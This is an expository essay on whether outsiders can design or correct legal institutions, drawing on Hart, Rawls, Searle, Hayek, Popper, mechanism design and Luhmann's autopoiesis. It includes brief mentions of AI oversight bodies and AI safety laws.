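# Can Legal Institutions Be Designed and Corrected from Outside?

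## What would it mean to design a legal institution from outside?

A legal institution is a lasting set of rules and practices that creates roles and fixes what the people in those roles may, must and can do. Courts, legislatures, police forces and regulatory agencies are examples. People who hold no role in an institution often try to shape it. Foreign lawyers draft constitutions, lenders ask governments to reorganise their courts, and reformers copy an agency that seems to work well in a neighbouring country. Governments and companies now face a similar task with oversight bodies, which examine and sometimes restrain those who develop or use advanced AI.

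Theorists disagree about whether outsiders can succeed at this, partly because they disagree about what sort of thing an institution is. Unlike a bridge, which stays up because of the properties of steel, a court exists only because people, above all its own officials, treat certain persons as judges and certain words as judgments.

### Rules that make a verdict possible

Regulative rules govern things that people could do without them. People could drive at 90 kilometres an hour on a road with no speed limit; a limit only makes some of that driving unlawful. Constitutive rules make an act or role possible at all. In a trial without a jury, the defendant becomes a convicted offender when the judge pronounces the word "guilty". A spectator who says the same word, even with better reasons, changes nobody's legal position. At least two constitutive rules give the judge's word its effect. One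 makes this person a judge, and another makes that word, at that point in the trial, a verdict.

The philosopher John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, used baseball to explain the idea. People can throw a ball, run, or swing a piece of wood without a game, but they can steal a base or strike out only in a game of baseball. Rawls called an activity with this structure a practice, and counted trials and parliaments among the examples. Taking part in a practice limits the questions one can sensibly ask. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because he thinks four would be best on this occasion has misunderstood baseball or is joking. He can argue over dinner that four strikes would make a better game, but he is then speaking in what Rawls described as the office of a reformer, not as a batter.

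Searle (2018), in *Constitutive Rules*, credits Rawls as a forerunner and gives such rules the typical form "X counts as Y in context C". The result of one rule can be the input to the next. Certain words count as a guilty verdict, the verdict counts as a conviction, and a conviction may count as a ground for losing a licence. Each layer brings what Searle calls deontic powers, meaning rights, duties, permissions and the like, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. A jailer who doesn't want to hold a prisoner still has a duty to do it. All this depends on human acceptance, but people can still be wrong about it, for example by believing that the court acquitted a defendant it convicted.

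Real institutions mix the two kinds of rule. The United States Constitution sets up the organs of government, and its First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. A rule's wording doesn't settle which kind it is. *In defence of constitutive rules* (Roversi, 2021) borrows an example from the jurist Neil MacCormick, "Broken bottles count as weapons in pub brawls". This rule has Searle's form, but it only brings broken bottles under existing rules about weapons.

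Some theorists doubt that constitutive rules are a separate kind of rule. They see a constitutive rule as a bundle of regulative rules plus some terminology, a view Roversi attributes to the legal philosopher Alf Ross and several others. "Judge" would then be shorthand for a long list of instructions about who must obey whom, and when. It seems an outside designer could adjust such a list item by item.

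Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, rejected the reduction with the case of land. Two orders, to use a plot if you occupied it first and to keep off if someone else did, may produce the correct behavior, but they do not add up to a *right* to the plot. Roversi replies with the case of a student who has failed an exam and needs a week or two of private tuition. The professor declines, having already done what the rules require, and the student retorts, "But you are a professor!" The retort makes sense, and it appeals to the purpose of the role, which no list of duties contains. If these replies succeed, designers can still write constitutive rules. But the replies suggest that such rules confer a status, and that people will then reason from that status in ways the text does not list.

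### Hart's account of officials and their rules

Unlike most games, law has a large apparatus for changing and applying its own rules. The standard description of this apparatus comes from H.L.A. Hart (1961), in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the central chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Hart argued against John Austin and other early positivists, who explained law as a sovereign's commands backed by threats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001), they saw law as by nature an instrument of social control in the hands of the powerful. Hart objected that a gunman's orders are also commands backed by threats. The gunman's victim may have no real choice about handing over the money, but nobody would say the victim has an obligation to pay.

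Hart asks the reader to imagine a community that has only primary rules, which require people to do or refrain from things, such as rules against violence and theft. This might work in a small, close-knit group, but in a larger one, nobody can settle doubts about what the rules are, nobody can deliberately change them, and quarrels over whether someone broke a rule drag on. Secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules, remedy these defects. The rule of recognition is the shared practice by which officials identify what counts as law, for instance by asking whether a certain assembly enacted it. Rules of change empower people to make new rules and repeal old ones. Rules of adjudication empower people to decide with authority whether someone broke a rule, and define the concepts of judge, court, jurisdiction and judgment.

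Hart noticed that when a judge decides with authority that someone broke a rule, the judge unavoidably also decides with authority what the rule is. Anyone with jurisdiction therefore has some control over the meaning of texts that other people wrote.

*Why Law Might Emerge* (Gardner, 2013) presents the origin of legal officials as a regress. Only law can qualify people to make law, so every lawmaker seems to depend on a further law, and that law on a further lawmaker, without end. Gardner reads Hart as answering that the highest officials are qualified by custom, a practice that they themselves maintain by following it. An outsider's document can become the text that this practice refers to, but the practice must still exist among the officials.

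Hart also distinguished between an internal and an external point of view. People who take the internal point of view accept the rules and use them to guide their own conduct and criticise other people's. An observer who takes the external point of view does not accept the rules, and in the extreme case records only regularities. After watching a traffic signal for weeks, such an observer might conclude that cars will probably stop when the light turns red, whereas the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of Hart's book, applies the contrast to judges, who treat the breach of a rule as the justification for punishing, while a spectator may see only a sign that punishment is likely.

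### Outside what?

The word "outside" can mean at least four things, which are easily confused. In the plainest sense, an outside designer is a person or body that tries to shape an institution without holding a role in it, such as a consultant, a donor or a campaigner. Whether someone is outside depends on which institution is meant. A member of parliament has no role in the courts but has one in the wider legal system, and so can help pass a statute that binds judges, while a consultant can only recommend one.

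The outsider can also be another legal order. A foreign legislature or an international tribunal has its own officials and its own practice of recognition, and its acts are valid law under its own rules. But a foreign judgment has force in a local court only if the local rules give it force.

Politics and science are outside law in yet another sense, because they use different kinds of reasoning. A toxicologist may convince every colleague that a chemical causes cancer, but in court that finding is evidence, subject to rules about who may testify and which side bears the burden of proof. The same person can act on both sides of this boundary, as when a justice minister leaves a party meeting and signs a regulation. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann and the jurist Gunther Teubner built theories of law around this boundary.

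"Outside" can also describe the analyst's standpoint, which Hart called the external point of view. This standpoint depends little on where someone works. A judge can take it when predicting how colleagues will vote, and many people who live under a rule treat it only as a sign of possible punishment. Hart distinguished degrees of this view. One observer watches a traffic light and notes only that cars tend to stop when it turns red, while another reports that the group accepts certain rules without personally accepting them. A designer needs at least the second observer's view, because someone who speaks only of movements and probabilities has no use for the words "judge" and "verdict" and so cannot write down what the new court ought to be.

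### Founding and correcting

An outsider may want to found an institution or to correct an existing one by changing how it works. An existing institution already has officials, with powers, habits and a shared sense of what counts as a valid instruction. A founder has no incumbents to contend with, but also nobody whose acts already count as official. Rawls remarked that "Blue-prints for a practice do not make a practice", because there have to be people who engage in it. A charter for a court, however well drafted, does not create a court until some people sit as judges under it and others treat their decisions as binding.

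Drafting a set of rules can still expose a bad design, as an example from Rawls shows. Critics of utilitarianism had argued that the theory would approve of hanging an innocent man if this stopped a wave of crime. Rawls replied by asking what institution would do the hanging. He imagined "telishment", under which senior judges and other officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent person whenever they think society will benefit. He asked who would check these officials, and how anyone could tell an authorised deception from an unauthorised one. After every later conviction, the public would wonder whether the prisoner was guilty. Rawls concluded, without having to build the institution, that it would almost certainly serve no useful purpose. This kind of reasoning doesn't establish whether people will take up a good design.

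Institutions can also start without any design. Searle notes that a group may treat someone as its leader, with no earlier rule for choosing one, and the status exists from then on. A founder who has a plan still needs this kind of acceptance from somebody.

### The self-reference thesis and its rival

The self-reference thesis is the view that when an institution defines its own roles, the people in those roles also use its rules to decide what any outside intervention means. The argument is as follows.

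1. The institution's actors have their powers only through its rules.
2. An outside instruction takes effect only if those actors act on it.
3. They judge it by the institution's own criteria.
4. So outsiders can prompt change in the institution but cannot determine what it becomes.

Suppose a foreign foundation sends every trial court in a country a manual with a new test for granting bail. The manual cannot itself release anyone, because the country's rules give that power only to judges. Judges who read it will want to know whether it is a statute, a binding regulation or just advice, and will read it alongside earlier bail decisions. Some may adopt the test, some may cite it to support what they already did, and others may ignore it.

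The claim about powers in premise 1 is close to Hart's remark, in *Persistent Questions*, that courts and legislatures are "themselves creatures of law". The claim covers only legal powers. An outsider with soldiers or money can still put pressure on judges through their salaries or through threats to them and their families. A threat may well get one judge to sign an order. A defender of the thesis will reply that the order stands only if other officials treat it as valid. An opponent will answer that a general who can frighten all the officials at once determines a good deal about the institution.

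The argument depends more on premise 3, that officials judge an instruction by the institution's own criteria. This premise is partly a claim about how people behave. Hart's theory requires officials to take the internal point of view towards the rule of recognition, but an individual official may be lazy, frightened or corrupt. The criteria also may not form a definite list. Roversi's student argued from the purpose of being a professor, and the professor kept thinking about the argument for the rest of the day. Ronald Dworkin, one of Hart's leading critics, argued that officials routinely dispute even the basic criteria of legal validity. Some positivists reply that real disputes of this sort are rare, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Dworkin was right, insiders will be harder to predict, but they may also be easier to influence, since an outsider can contribute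 an argument to a dispute they are already having.

The strongest of the conclusion's three versions is that outside design is impossible, because no outsider can ever determine what an institution becomes. The premises alone do not establish this. They show that the insiders' acts are necessary, but an outsider who knew the insiders' criteria well enough, or who had written them at the founding, might still give an instruction that the insiders would carry out to the letter. To rule this out, the thesis needs the further claim that no instruction, however carefully worded, can settle how it is to be applied. One clear case of an institution that turned out as outsiders specified, because they specified it, would count heavily against the claim of impossibility.

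On a more modest version, outsiders can bring about changes but cannot reliably foresee what those changes will be. The Homestead Act of 1862, which Searle discusses for another purpose, illustrates the difficulty. Under this United States law, a settler who lived on, built on and farmed 160 acres for five years became the owner. The law was meant to create small family farms, but members of the same family applied for adjoining plots and ended up with one large farm. The plan went wrong even though the rule did make people owners, as a constitutive rule should. However, the surprise came from the settlers, who were subject to the rule and had no part in administering it. Unpredictable results are therefore weak evidence for the self-reference thesis unless one can trace them to the way officials read their instructions.

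The mildest version is that outside design works only through insiders. This follows almost directly from premises 1 and 2 and leaves open how hard insiders are to steer. A designer could readily accept it and treat the selection, training and pay of officials as parts of the design.

The rival engineering view holds that people can design an institution for a purpose, test it and repair it, much as they do with other artefacts. Its supporters think designers can also plan for how officials will react, using incentives, trials and mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules will lead self-interested people to a chosen outcome.

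## How does the engineering view work, and can a designer know enough?

Roscoe Pound, dean of Harvard Law School from 1916 to 1936, gave the engineering view its legal vocabulary. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Law* (1922), he described the history of law as "a continually more efficacious social engineering". People press claims on one another and on the state, and no society can satisfy all of them. Pound wanted lawmakers to survey these claims, decide which ones the law should recognise and how far, and then look for ways to secure as many as possible with the least friction and waste. For example, a factory worker who loses a hand wants an income, while the employer wants predictable costs. A scheme that pays fixed sums regardless of fault may give both more of what they want than a lawsuit would.

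Pound thought there were limits to what lawmakers could achieve through law. In his 1917 essay *The Limits of Effective Legal Action*, he pointed out that courts have trouble establishing facts, that some duties are too intangible to enforce, and that the law depends on individuals to set it in motion.

The philosopher Karl Popper made finding mistakes central to the engineering view. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society to a plan, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time. A piecemeal engineer picks a specific evil, such as poverty among the unemployed, makes a limited change, compares the result with the expected one, and corrects the plan. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper added that a government with a grand plan must ignore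 many complaints, and so misses reports of its own mistakes.

Where the foreign foundation sent every trial court a new test for granting bail, a piecemeal engineer would persuade the legislature to try the test in three districts for a year, count how many released defendants missed their hearings, and drop the test if the other districts did better. The designer can be wrong at the start, as long as somebody notices the error while it is still easy to undo.

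### Ashby's limit on control

An institution also needs enough ways of responding to what goes wrong. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated this limit as the law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose a consumer protection office faces 16 kinds of problem and can issue 4 kinds of order, and that the same order produces a different result for each kind of problem. However the office matches orders to problems, it will produce at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 different results. To bring every case to the same result, it would need 16 kinds of order.

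Writers on the subject usually measure variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the law in this form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety that remains in the results people care about. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. Variety is measured here in bits, where *n* bits stand for 2ⁿ possibilities. The office faces 4 bits of disturbance and has 2 bits of response, so at least 2 bits remain, or four different results. If buffering absorbs 1 bit, the minimum falls to 1 bit, or two different results.

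People often quote a stronger version, that a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it ignores the buffering term K. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment. Institutions have buffers too. A tenant's deposit covers minor damage to a flat, so most disputes over such damage never reach a judge.

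The law sets a minimum, and meeting it doesn't guarantee good results. An agency that can only grant or revoke licences, for example, is likely to fall below that minimum if it must supervise hundreds of dissimilar firms. The usual remedy is to give officials discretion, which adds variety but also lets them decide part of the design.

An office that can issue sixteen kinds of order gains nothing from them if it cannot tell which problem it is facing. Ashby (1956) argues in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the amount of information a channel can carry limits how much regulation anyone can achieve.

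### Hayek on knowledge that nobody can collect

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning because much of the information a planner needs cannot reach the centre. Knowledge of everyone's wants and the available means never exists "in concentrated or integrated form". It is scattered among people such as the shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. If one mind had all this knowledge, finding the best use of the means would be an exercise in logic.

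Hayek conceded that a panel of experts may be the best holder of scientific knowledge, although somebody must first choose the experts. But people have to turn knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" into statistics before they can send it to a central office, and to do that they lump together things that differ in location or quality. A decision may depend on those differences. Hayek argued in later work that some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it. An experienced police sergeant, for example, may sense which quarrel is about to turn violent but be unable to list the signs.

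Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot" and let prices supply the other information he needs. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Courts and police forces have no such signal. A court registrar may know which lawyers always ask for a postponement, but no price carries that knowledge to the ministry of justice. The problem Hayek identified therefore applies to legal institutions more readily than his solution does.

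In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973, Hayek extended the argument to law. He attacked what he called constructivist rationalism, the belief that institutions serve human purposes only if somebody designed them to. Language, money and much of the common law grew out of the acts of many people, none of whom planned the whole. Such rules may embody experience that no living person could write down. *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism* traces both his jurisprudence and his economics to one account of the limits of human knowledge.

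Rules that grew without design are not necessarily good. Hayek accepted that judge-made law can reach a dead end from which only a legislature can rescue it. In the third volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he drafted a model constitution with a legislative assembly whose members would serve for fifteen years. He objected mainly to designers who try to settle particular results in advance, not to all institutional design.

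### Getting people to reveal what they know

Supporters of planning, including Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, replied that planners could match the performance of markets and correct their failures. Maskin (2007) writes in *Mechanism Design* that the economist Leonid Hurwicz found this debate frustrating because neither side had defined words like "decentralization". In papers of 1960 and 1972, Hurwicz made the dispute more exact by asking which rules would lead participants, for their own reasons, to use knowledge the designer lacks in a way that achieves the designer's goal. Maskin, who shared a Nobel prize with Hurwicz for this work, calls mechanism design the "engineering" side of economics.

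A mechanism consists of the messages each participant may send and a rule that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. In an election, the messages are ballots and the rule is the counting method. A mechanism is incentive compatible if participants who pursue their own aims do best by behaving as the design requires, which in the simplest case means telling the truth.

The second-price auction is the standard example. Three people want the same painting, which is worth 10 to Ann, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. Each knows only their own value, and the seller knows none of them. All three hand in sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids truthfully, Ann wins, pays 7, and is better off by 3.

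Ann cannot improve on this by lying. She pays 7 for the painting whatever she bids above 7, and if she bids less than 7 she loses the painting and her gain of 3. Ben could win only by bidding more than 10, and he would then lose 3 by paying 10 for something worth 7 to him. Cleo would lose 6 in the same way.

The same reasoning covers any values and any bids. Let *v* be the painting's value to a bidder and *p* the highest bid among the others. Winning gains the bidder *v* − *p*, so they want to win when *v* is greater than *p* and lose when it is smaller. Bidding exactly *v* achieves this whether or not the others bid honestly, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. If winners paid their own bids, Ann would want to bid just over 7 and would have to guess Ben's bid.

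The painting thus goes to the person who values it most, although the seller did not know who that was. The argument assumes that the bidders know their own values and do not collude. If Ann paid Ben to stay away, the price would drop to 4. The argument also assumes that the seller applies the rule honestly and doesn't slip in a false bid of 9.90. Designers often assume in this way that the people who run a mechanism will follow its rules.

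Mechanisms can also work without money. Maskin imagines an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Their rankings of the fuels depend on how much they care about the future. They know which of two possible states they are in, but the authority does not. The authority wants a fuel that both rank first or second.

| State | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Authority's goal |
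|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

Suppose the authority asks Alice and Bob which state they are in, and tosses a coin when their answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1", and the authority tosses a coin every time. It does better if Alice picks a row of the next table while Bob picks a column.

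| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob prefers the left column whatever Alice does. Alice expects this and picks the top row because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice prefers the bottom row whatever Bob does, and Bob then picks the right column because he prefers gas to nuclear power. The authority gets the fuel it wants in both states, although neither consumer cares about the authority's goal.

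Maskin also proved that no mechanism of this kind can achieve certain goals. Suppose the only change in preferences between the two states is that Alice swaps coal and nuclear power at the bottom of her list, but the authority wants oil in the first state and nuclear power in the second. Any stable pair of choices that leads to oil in the first state will still be stable in the second, because neither consumer has gained a reason to choose differently. A designer can learn this without building anything, much as Rawls could reject telishment on paper.

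Maskin reports that economists now broadly agree that Hayek was right about markets with many buyers and sellers and no significant effects on third parties. Where either condition fails, a mechanism can generally improve on the market. Myerson (2009) applies Hurwicz's ideas to the old dispute about socialism and finds that models of moral hazard, in which nobody can fully observe what people do, show socialism's disadvantages, while models of adverse selection, in which people have private information, may show its advantages.

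This answers only part of Hayek's objection, because mechanism design deals with dispersed knowledge only when the designer already knows what to ask. The energy authority already knows the four fuels, the two possible states and everyone's full ranking in each. It just doesn't know which state is the actual one. Alice can only say "top" or "bottom", so she can't tell the designer about a fifth fuel the designer has never thought of. The police sergeant's tacit knowledge can't be put into a message either.

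### High school places in New York

New York City's high school admissions met that requirement fairly well. More than 90,000 students enter the city's high schools each year. Before the 2003 reform, students applied to up to five programmes, which made their own offers, so some students received several offers and many received none. Many programmes could see where applicants had ranked them and favoured those who ranked them first, so families had a reason to lie about their preferences.

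The city turned to the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth. Under their system, a student ranks up to twelve programmes, and a computer first considers everyone for their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who move on to their next choice. A programme can still drop someone it has kept if a student it ranks higher applies later, and places become final only when the rejections stop. Being rejected by one programme therefore doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next. Programmes also no longer see how applicants ranked them. Students do best to rank programmes truthfully, except for some who would like to list more than twelve.

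*The New York City High School Match* (2005) reported that about 30,000 students went to schools they had not chosen in the year before the change, and about 3,000 in the first year after it. Some principals had also been concealing places to fill later with students they preferred, and more of these places became known after the change.

Outsiders specified how part of a public institution would work, and it largely worked that way. This is evidence against the claim that outside design is impossible, though a defender of the self-reference thesis can reply that city officials adopted the plan under their own powers. The case was also unusually favourable because a computer applied the central rule, so no official had to interpret it, and the city could count the results within a year. The new system did not create any more good schools.

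### Scott on local knowledge

The political scientist James Scott collected cases in which designers were misled by their measurements. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) begins with foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who wanted a steady yield of timber. They learned to calculate the wood in a standard tree, cleared mixed forest, and planted Norway spruce in straight rows. The first crop did very well. The damage took about a century to become plain, because the first trees had lived off soil that the old forest had built up. Scott quotes one estimate that production later fell by 20 to 30 percent. The foresters' tables had left out the undergrowth, insects and fallen branches that kept the soil fertile.

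Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain by doing something in a particular place. Formal rules depend on it more than the people who write them realise. Paris taxi drivers sometimes protest by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brings traffic to a halt. Traffic normally keeps moving partly because the drivers know which rules to bend.

Scott did not conclude that all planning fails. The worst disasters in the book, such as Soviet collectivisation, combined simplified categories with great confidence in science, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. New York's families, in contrast, could complain, sue or vote. Still, the foresters measured their results carefully and the results were good for decades, so a trial is little help if the harm appears after the evaluation ends.

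### When designers get what they intended

Political scientists often explain an institution by what it now does, as if someone had built it for that purpose. In *The Limits of Design* (2000), Pierson asked what would have to be true for such explanations to hold. The founders would have to choose the institution's features for their effects, care about effects in the distant future, and foresee them fairly accurately. If they fell short, learning or competition would have to weed out bad designs later, and the institution would have to be easy enough to change.

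Founders may copy a form just because it looks proper. Sociologists have found the same organisational forms in very different settings, which suggests to them that the adopters wanted legitimacy more than efficiency. A form copied for that reason may suit its new setting badly.

Founders who do care about effects may care only about the next election. In 1981 an adviser proposed work on the long-term finances of American pensions to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. Stockman refused to use political capital on a problem that somebody else would face in 2010. Politicians can sometimes commit themselves to longer-term goals by limiting their own power, as English monarchs did when they gave Parliament much of their power over finance, which made it easier for the monarchs to borrow. Pierson thinks such devices work best for budgets and money, where others can easily check whether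 politicians keep their promises. They tend to be weakest when people are founding new institutions, because the stable surroundings they rely on don't exist yet.

Even patient founders misjudge how their institutions will develop. The framers of the United States Constitution had state legislatures choose the senators, who were supposed to represent the states. Senators gradually freed themselves from the legislatures' supervision, and in 1913 the Seventeenth Amendment let voters elect them directly. Canada's founders wanted a strongly centralised federation, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. They left the provinces in charge of several subjects that seemed minor. Those subjects became important when governments expanded into social policy and economic management, and Canada is now much less centralised than the United States.

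Correcting an institution after it has been set up is harder in politics than in business. A badly organised firm loses money, and its rivals take its customers. A country has only one electoral law at a time, so voters cannot switch to a competing one. Politics has nothing like a price to show that an institution is failing, and years may pass between a decision and its effects. Politicians also deliberately make institutions hard to change, because their opponents may be in charge next. People build careers and businesses around the existing rules, which makes even poor rules harder to replace.

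Pierson does not think favourable conditions are rare. New York's school match had most of them, including a definite goal and quick results. They are harder to find when someone is writing a constitution.

### The expected case and the contested case

Boer and Sileno (2026), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, see another difference between engineering and law. Engineers, especially in machine learning, usually judge a system by its overall performance on the cases they expect. A legal system concentrates on exceptional cases, especially those in which someone complains. Suppose the school match sends a girl who uses a wheelchair to a building without a lift. The fall from 30,000 to 3,000 does not help her. She needs someone who will hear her complaint and has the power to change the result.

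Boer and Sileno argue that no designer can eliminate this step through programming, because institutions exist partly to deal with situations nobody could anticipate. Anyone who proposes to automate an institutional function should therefore be able to explain what happens when a person contests a decision, and how the challenge reaches someone who can revise the decision.

In a footnote they make a large exemption for safety engineering and incident response. Aircraft designers spend much of their effort on rare failures, and investigators study crashes so that manufacturers can change the next aircraft. An engineer could therefore accept most of the argument and reply that institutional design should learn from aviation. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the parties to a lawsuit often disagree about whether anything went wrong, whereas everyone at a crash site agrees that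 something did. Before a court can repair a failure, it has to decide whether there was one, and by what standard.

### What piecemeal design can survive

Hayek's point about dispersed knowledge barely weakens Popper's version of engineering, because a piecemeal designer can leave most decisions to people on the spot and needs only enough information to notice when a change has made things worse. Scott reached similar conclusions, advising planners to take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, and expect surprises. Officials can also satisfy Ashby's law if they have enough different responses or can call on someone who does.

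Effects that appear slowly cause more trouble. No pilot scheme would have revealed what Canada's division of powers would mean once governments took on social policy. Piecemeal designers can still react when such an effect appears, but by then the repair may be large.

Pierson's account of why institutions resist change is the most serious objection to the engineering view, since Popper's method depends on being able to undo mistakes. Designers can partly address this. For example, a legislature can write a law that expires after five years unless it votes to renew it. But a party that expects to lose power will want its reforms to last, and people with a stake in a temporary scheme will lobby to keep it. Some institutions also can't be tested on a small scale. A country can test a bail rule in three districts, but it can't run a supreme court for a third of its citizens and compare the results.

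For contested cases, a designer can supply an appeal body, deadlines and a duty to give reasons. The members of that body will decide what the designer's rules mean. If the designer dislikes their reading and issues a correction, they will interpret the correction too. Popper's method doesn't solve this problem because it relies on a correction, once issued, meaning what its author intended, which is false under Luhmann's theory of law.

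## Do legal systems reinterpret whatever is imposed on them?

Niklas Luhmann, a sociologist trained in law, argued from the early 1980s that a modern legal system produces everything it consists of, so outside demands become law only in a form that existing law gives them. He borrowed the idea from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis, or "self-making", for the way a living cell uses its own parts to make the parts that keep it going. Food and heat affect the cell, but its own chemistry determines what happens to them.

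### Luhmann's theory step by step

For Luhmann, a legal system consists of communications, meaning things people say or write that others understand, rather than judges or court buildings. Baxter (1998), in *Autopoiesis and the 'Relative Autonomy' of Law*, gives the example of a landowner who tells someone "get off my property". The remark belongs to the legal system if it invokes a legal right to keep people out, even with no lawyer present, but a complaint that the visitor is rude does not.

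Luhmann draws this line with a code, a pair of opposite values. Legal communications are about whether something is legal or illegal, while scientific ones are about whether something is true or false. The code alone cannot decide a case, so lawyers also need what Luhmann calls programmes, the statutes, precedents and procedures that determine which value applies. Programmes change all the time without changing the code.

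Operational closure is Luhmann's claim that only legal operations can produce further legal operations. A judgment relies on statutes and earlier judgments, and later judgments rely on it. *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* (Teubner, 1984) describes a circle in which decisions are valid because of rules, and rules are valid because courts apply them in decisions. A sermon or an economic forecast has no legal force on its own.

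Judges still take in facts from outside the law, which Luhmann calls cognitive openness. He thinks this openness depends on closure, because legal rules determine which facts a court looks for. For example, a court will hear evidence about factory inspections if a manufacturer is liable only for carelessness, but the same evidence may be irrelevant if the manufacturer is liable for every defect.

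Luhmann also distinguishes two kinds of expectation. People revise cognitive expectations when events disappoint them, as a forecaster does after unexpected rain, but they keep normative expectations even when these are disappointed. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) gives the example of a court that learns of a theft and applies the rule against stealing rather than concluding that the rule was mistaken. Luhmann thought the function of law was to let people keep relying on certain expectations even though others sometimes violate them.

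Law has lasting connections with politics and the economy, which Luhmann calls structural couplings. A constitution connects law with politics. Politicians see it as the organisation of power, while judges see it as a text to interpret. Property and contract connect law with the economy. Traders see a sale as an exchange, while their lawyers see it as a contract. These couplings let some outside events affect the law regularly but keep most others out.

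### Why Luhmann rejected social engineering through law

Suppose a legislature caps rents to help poor tenants. Politicians see the vote as a victory over the opposition. Judges treat the cap as valid because the legislature followed the right procedure, and they have to fit it into existing tenancy law. They may have to decide whether a "service charge" counts as rent. Landlords then treat the judges' version of the rule as a cost, and they may comply, sell their flats or spend less on repairs. Judges and landlords have therefore both reinterpreted the legislature's purpose before it reaches a tenant.

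Luhmann accepted that the cap would have effects but denied that the people who imposed it could control them. According to *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* (Ubilla, 2024), Luhmann also thought that using law for social engineering would endanger the law itself, a problem he called "overstrain". If judges asked in every case whether enforcing the cap would really help the poor, nobody would know the rule until a court had weighed the consequences, and people could no longer rely on their normative expectations.

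Luhmann's warning is more persuasive against judges who experiment than against legislatures that do. A legislature can evaluate the cap after a year and repeal it, while judges apply it as written until then. The legislature can therefore follow Popper's advice to compare every reform with its expected result and correct it, even though the warning seems to contradict that advice.

### The regulatory trilemma

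Teubner adopted most of Luhmann's theory but wanted to know what regulators could still achieve. He identified three ways direct regulation fails and called them the regulatory trilemma. As Lourenço (2010) summarises them in *Autopoetic Social Systems Theory*, a law may fail to change what people do, erode something valuable in the activity it regulates, or lose its own coherence.

Business people often ignore contract law. The legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed manufacturers in Wisconsin for a study published in 1963 and found that they commonly settled disputes without mentioning the contract or the law. The jurist Hugh Collins, whose work Lourenço discusses, attributes such behavior to the competing demands of the contract, the particular deal and the longer business relationship. For example, a supplier who sues over a late payment may lose the customer even if the suit succeeds.

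Regulation can damage the activity it regulates, as it did in American schools. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required yearly tests in reading and mathematics and penalised schools that fell short. In 2007 the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, reported that 44 percent of school districts had cut time in elementary schools for other subjects or activities. Schools had responded to the law by cutting time for things that legislators presumably also valued.

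Luhmann gave an example of damage to the law itself: constitutional courts in the United States and Germany increasingly weigh competing values case by case. This lets judges consider more interests, but he thought it weakened the network of definite legal concepts and left an approach that was flexible and "vacuous". Baxter is sceptical of Luhmann's further claim that the change has politicised constitutional law.

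Direct regulation does not always fail in one of these ways. When Britain made front seat belts compulsory in 1983, the share of drivers and front passengers who wore them rose from about 40 percent to over 90 percent. A defender of Teubner could reply that wearing a seat belt is a simple act, whereas schools and markets are organised activities with standards of their own. This is plausible, but the trilemma would then apply only to organised activities of that kind.

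### Reflexive law, and where Teubner and Luhmann part

Teubner's proposed solution was reflexive law, which sets procedures and organisation for self-regulation instead of prescribing results. To improve wages, for example, a legislature could fix them directly. Under reflexive law, it would give unions the right to bargain, require employers to show them the accounts, and let the two sides settle the wage. Some recent AI laws work similarly by requiring developers to write and publish their own safety plans.

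Teubner placed reflexive law after two older types. Formal law gives people general rules for making contracts and holding property, and otherwise leaves them alone. Welfare states adopted substantive law, which aims at particular results, because unregulated markets had caused harm. In his 1984 article, Teubner objected that substantive law assumes too simple a picture of cause and effect, in which a legislature chooses a goal, writes a programme to achieve it, and changes behaviour. He suggested that regulators treat an industry as a "black box" whose inner workings they cannot see. Regulators can still learn from repeated dealings how the industry tends to respond, and the industry can learn the same about them.

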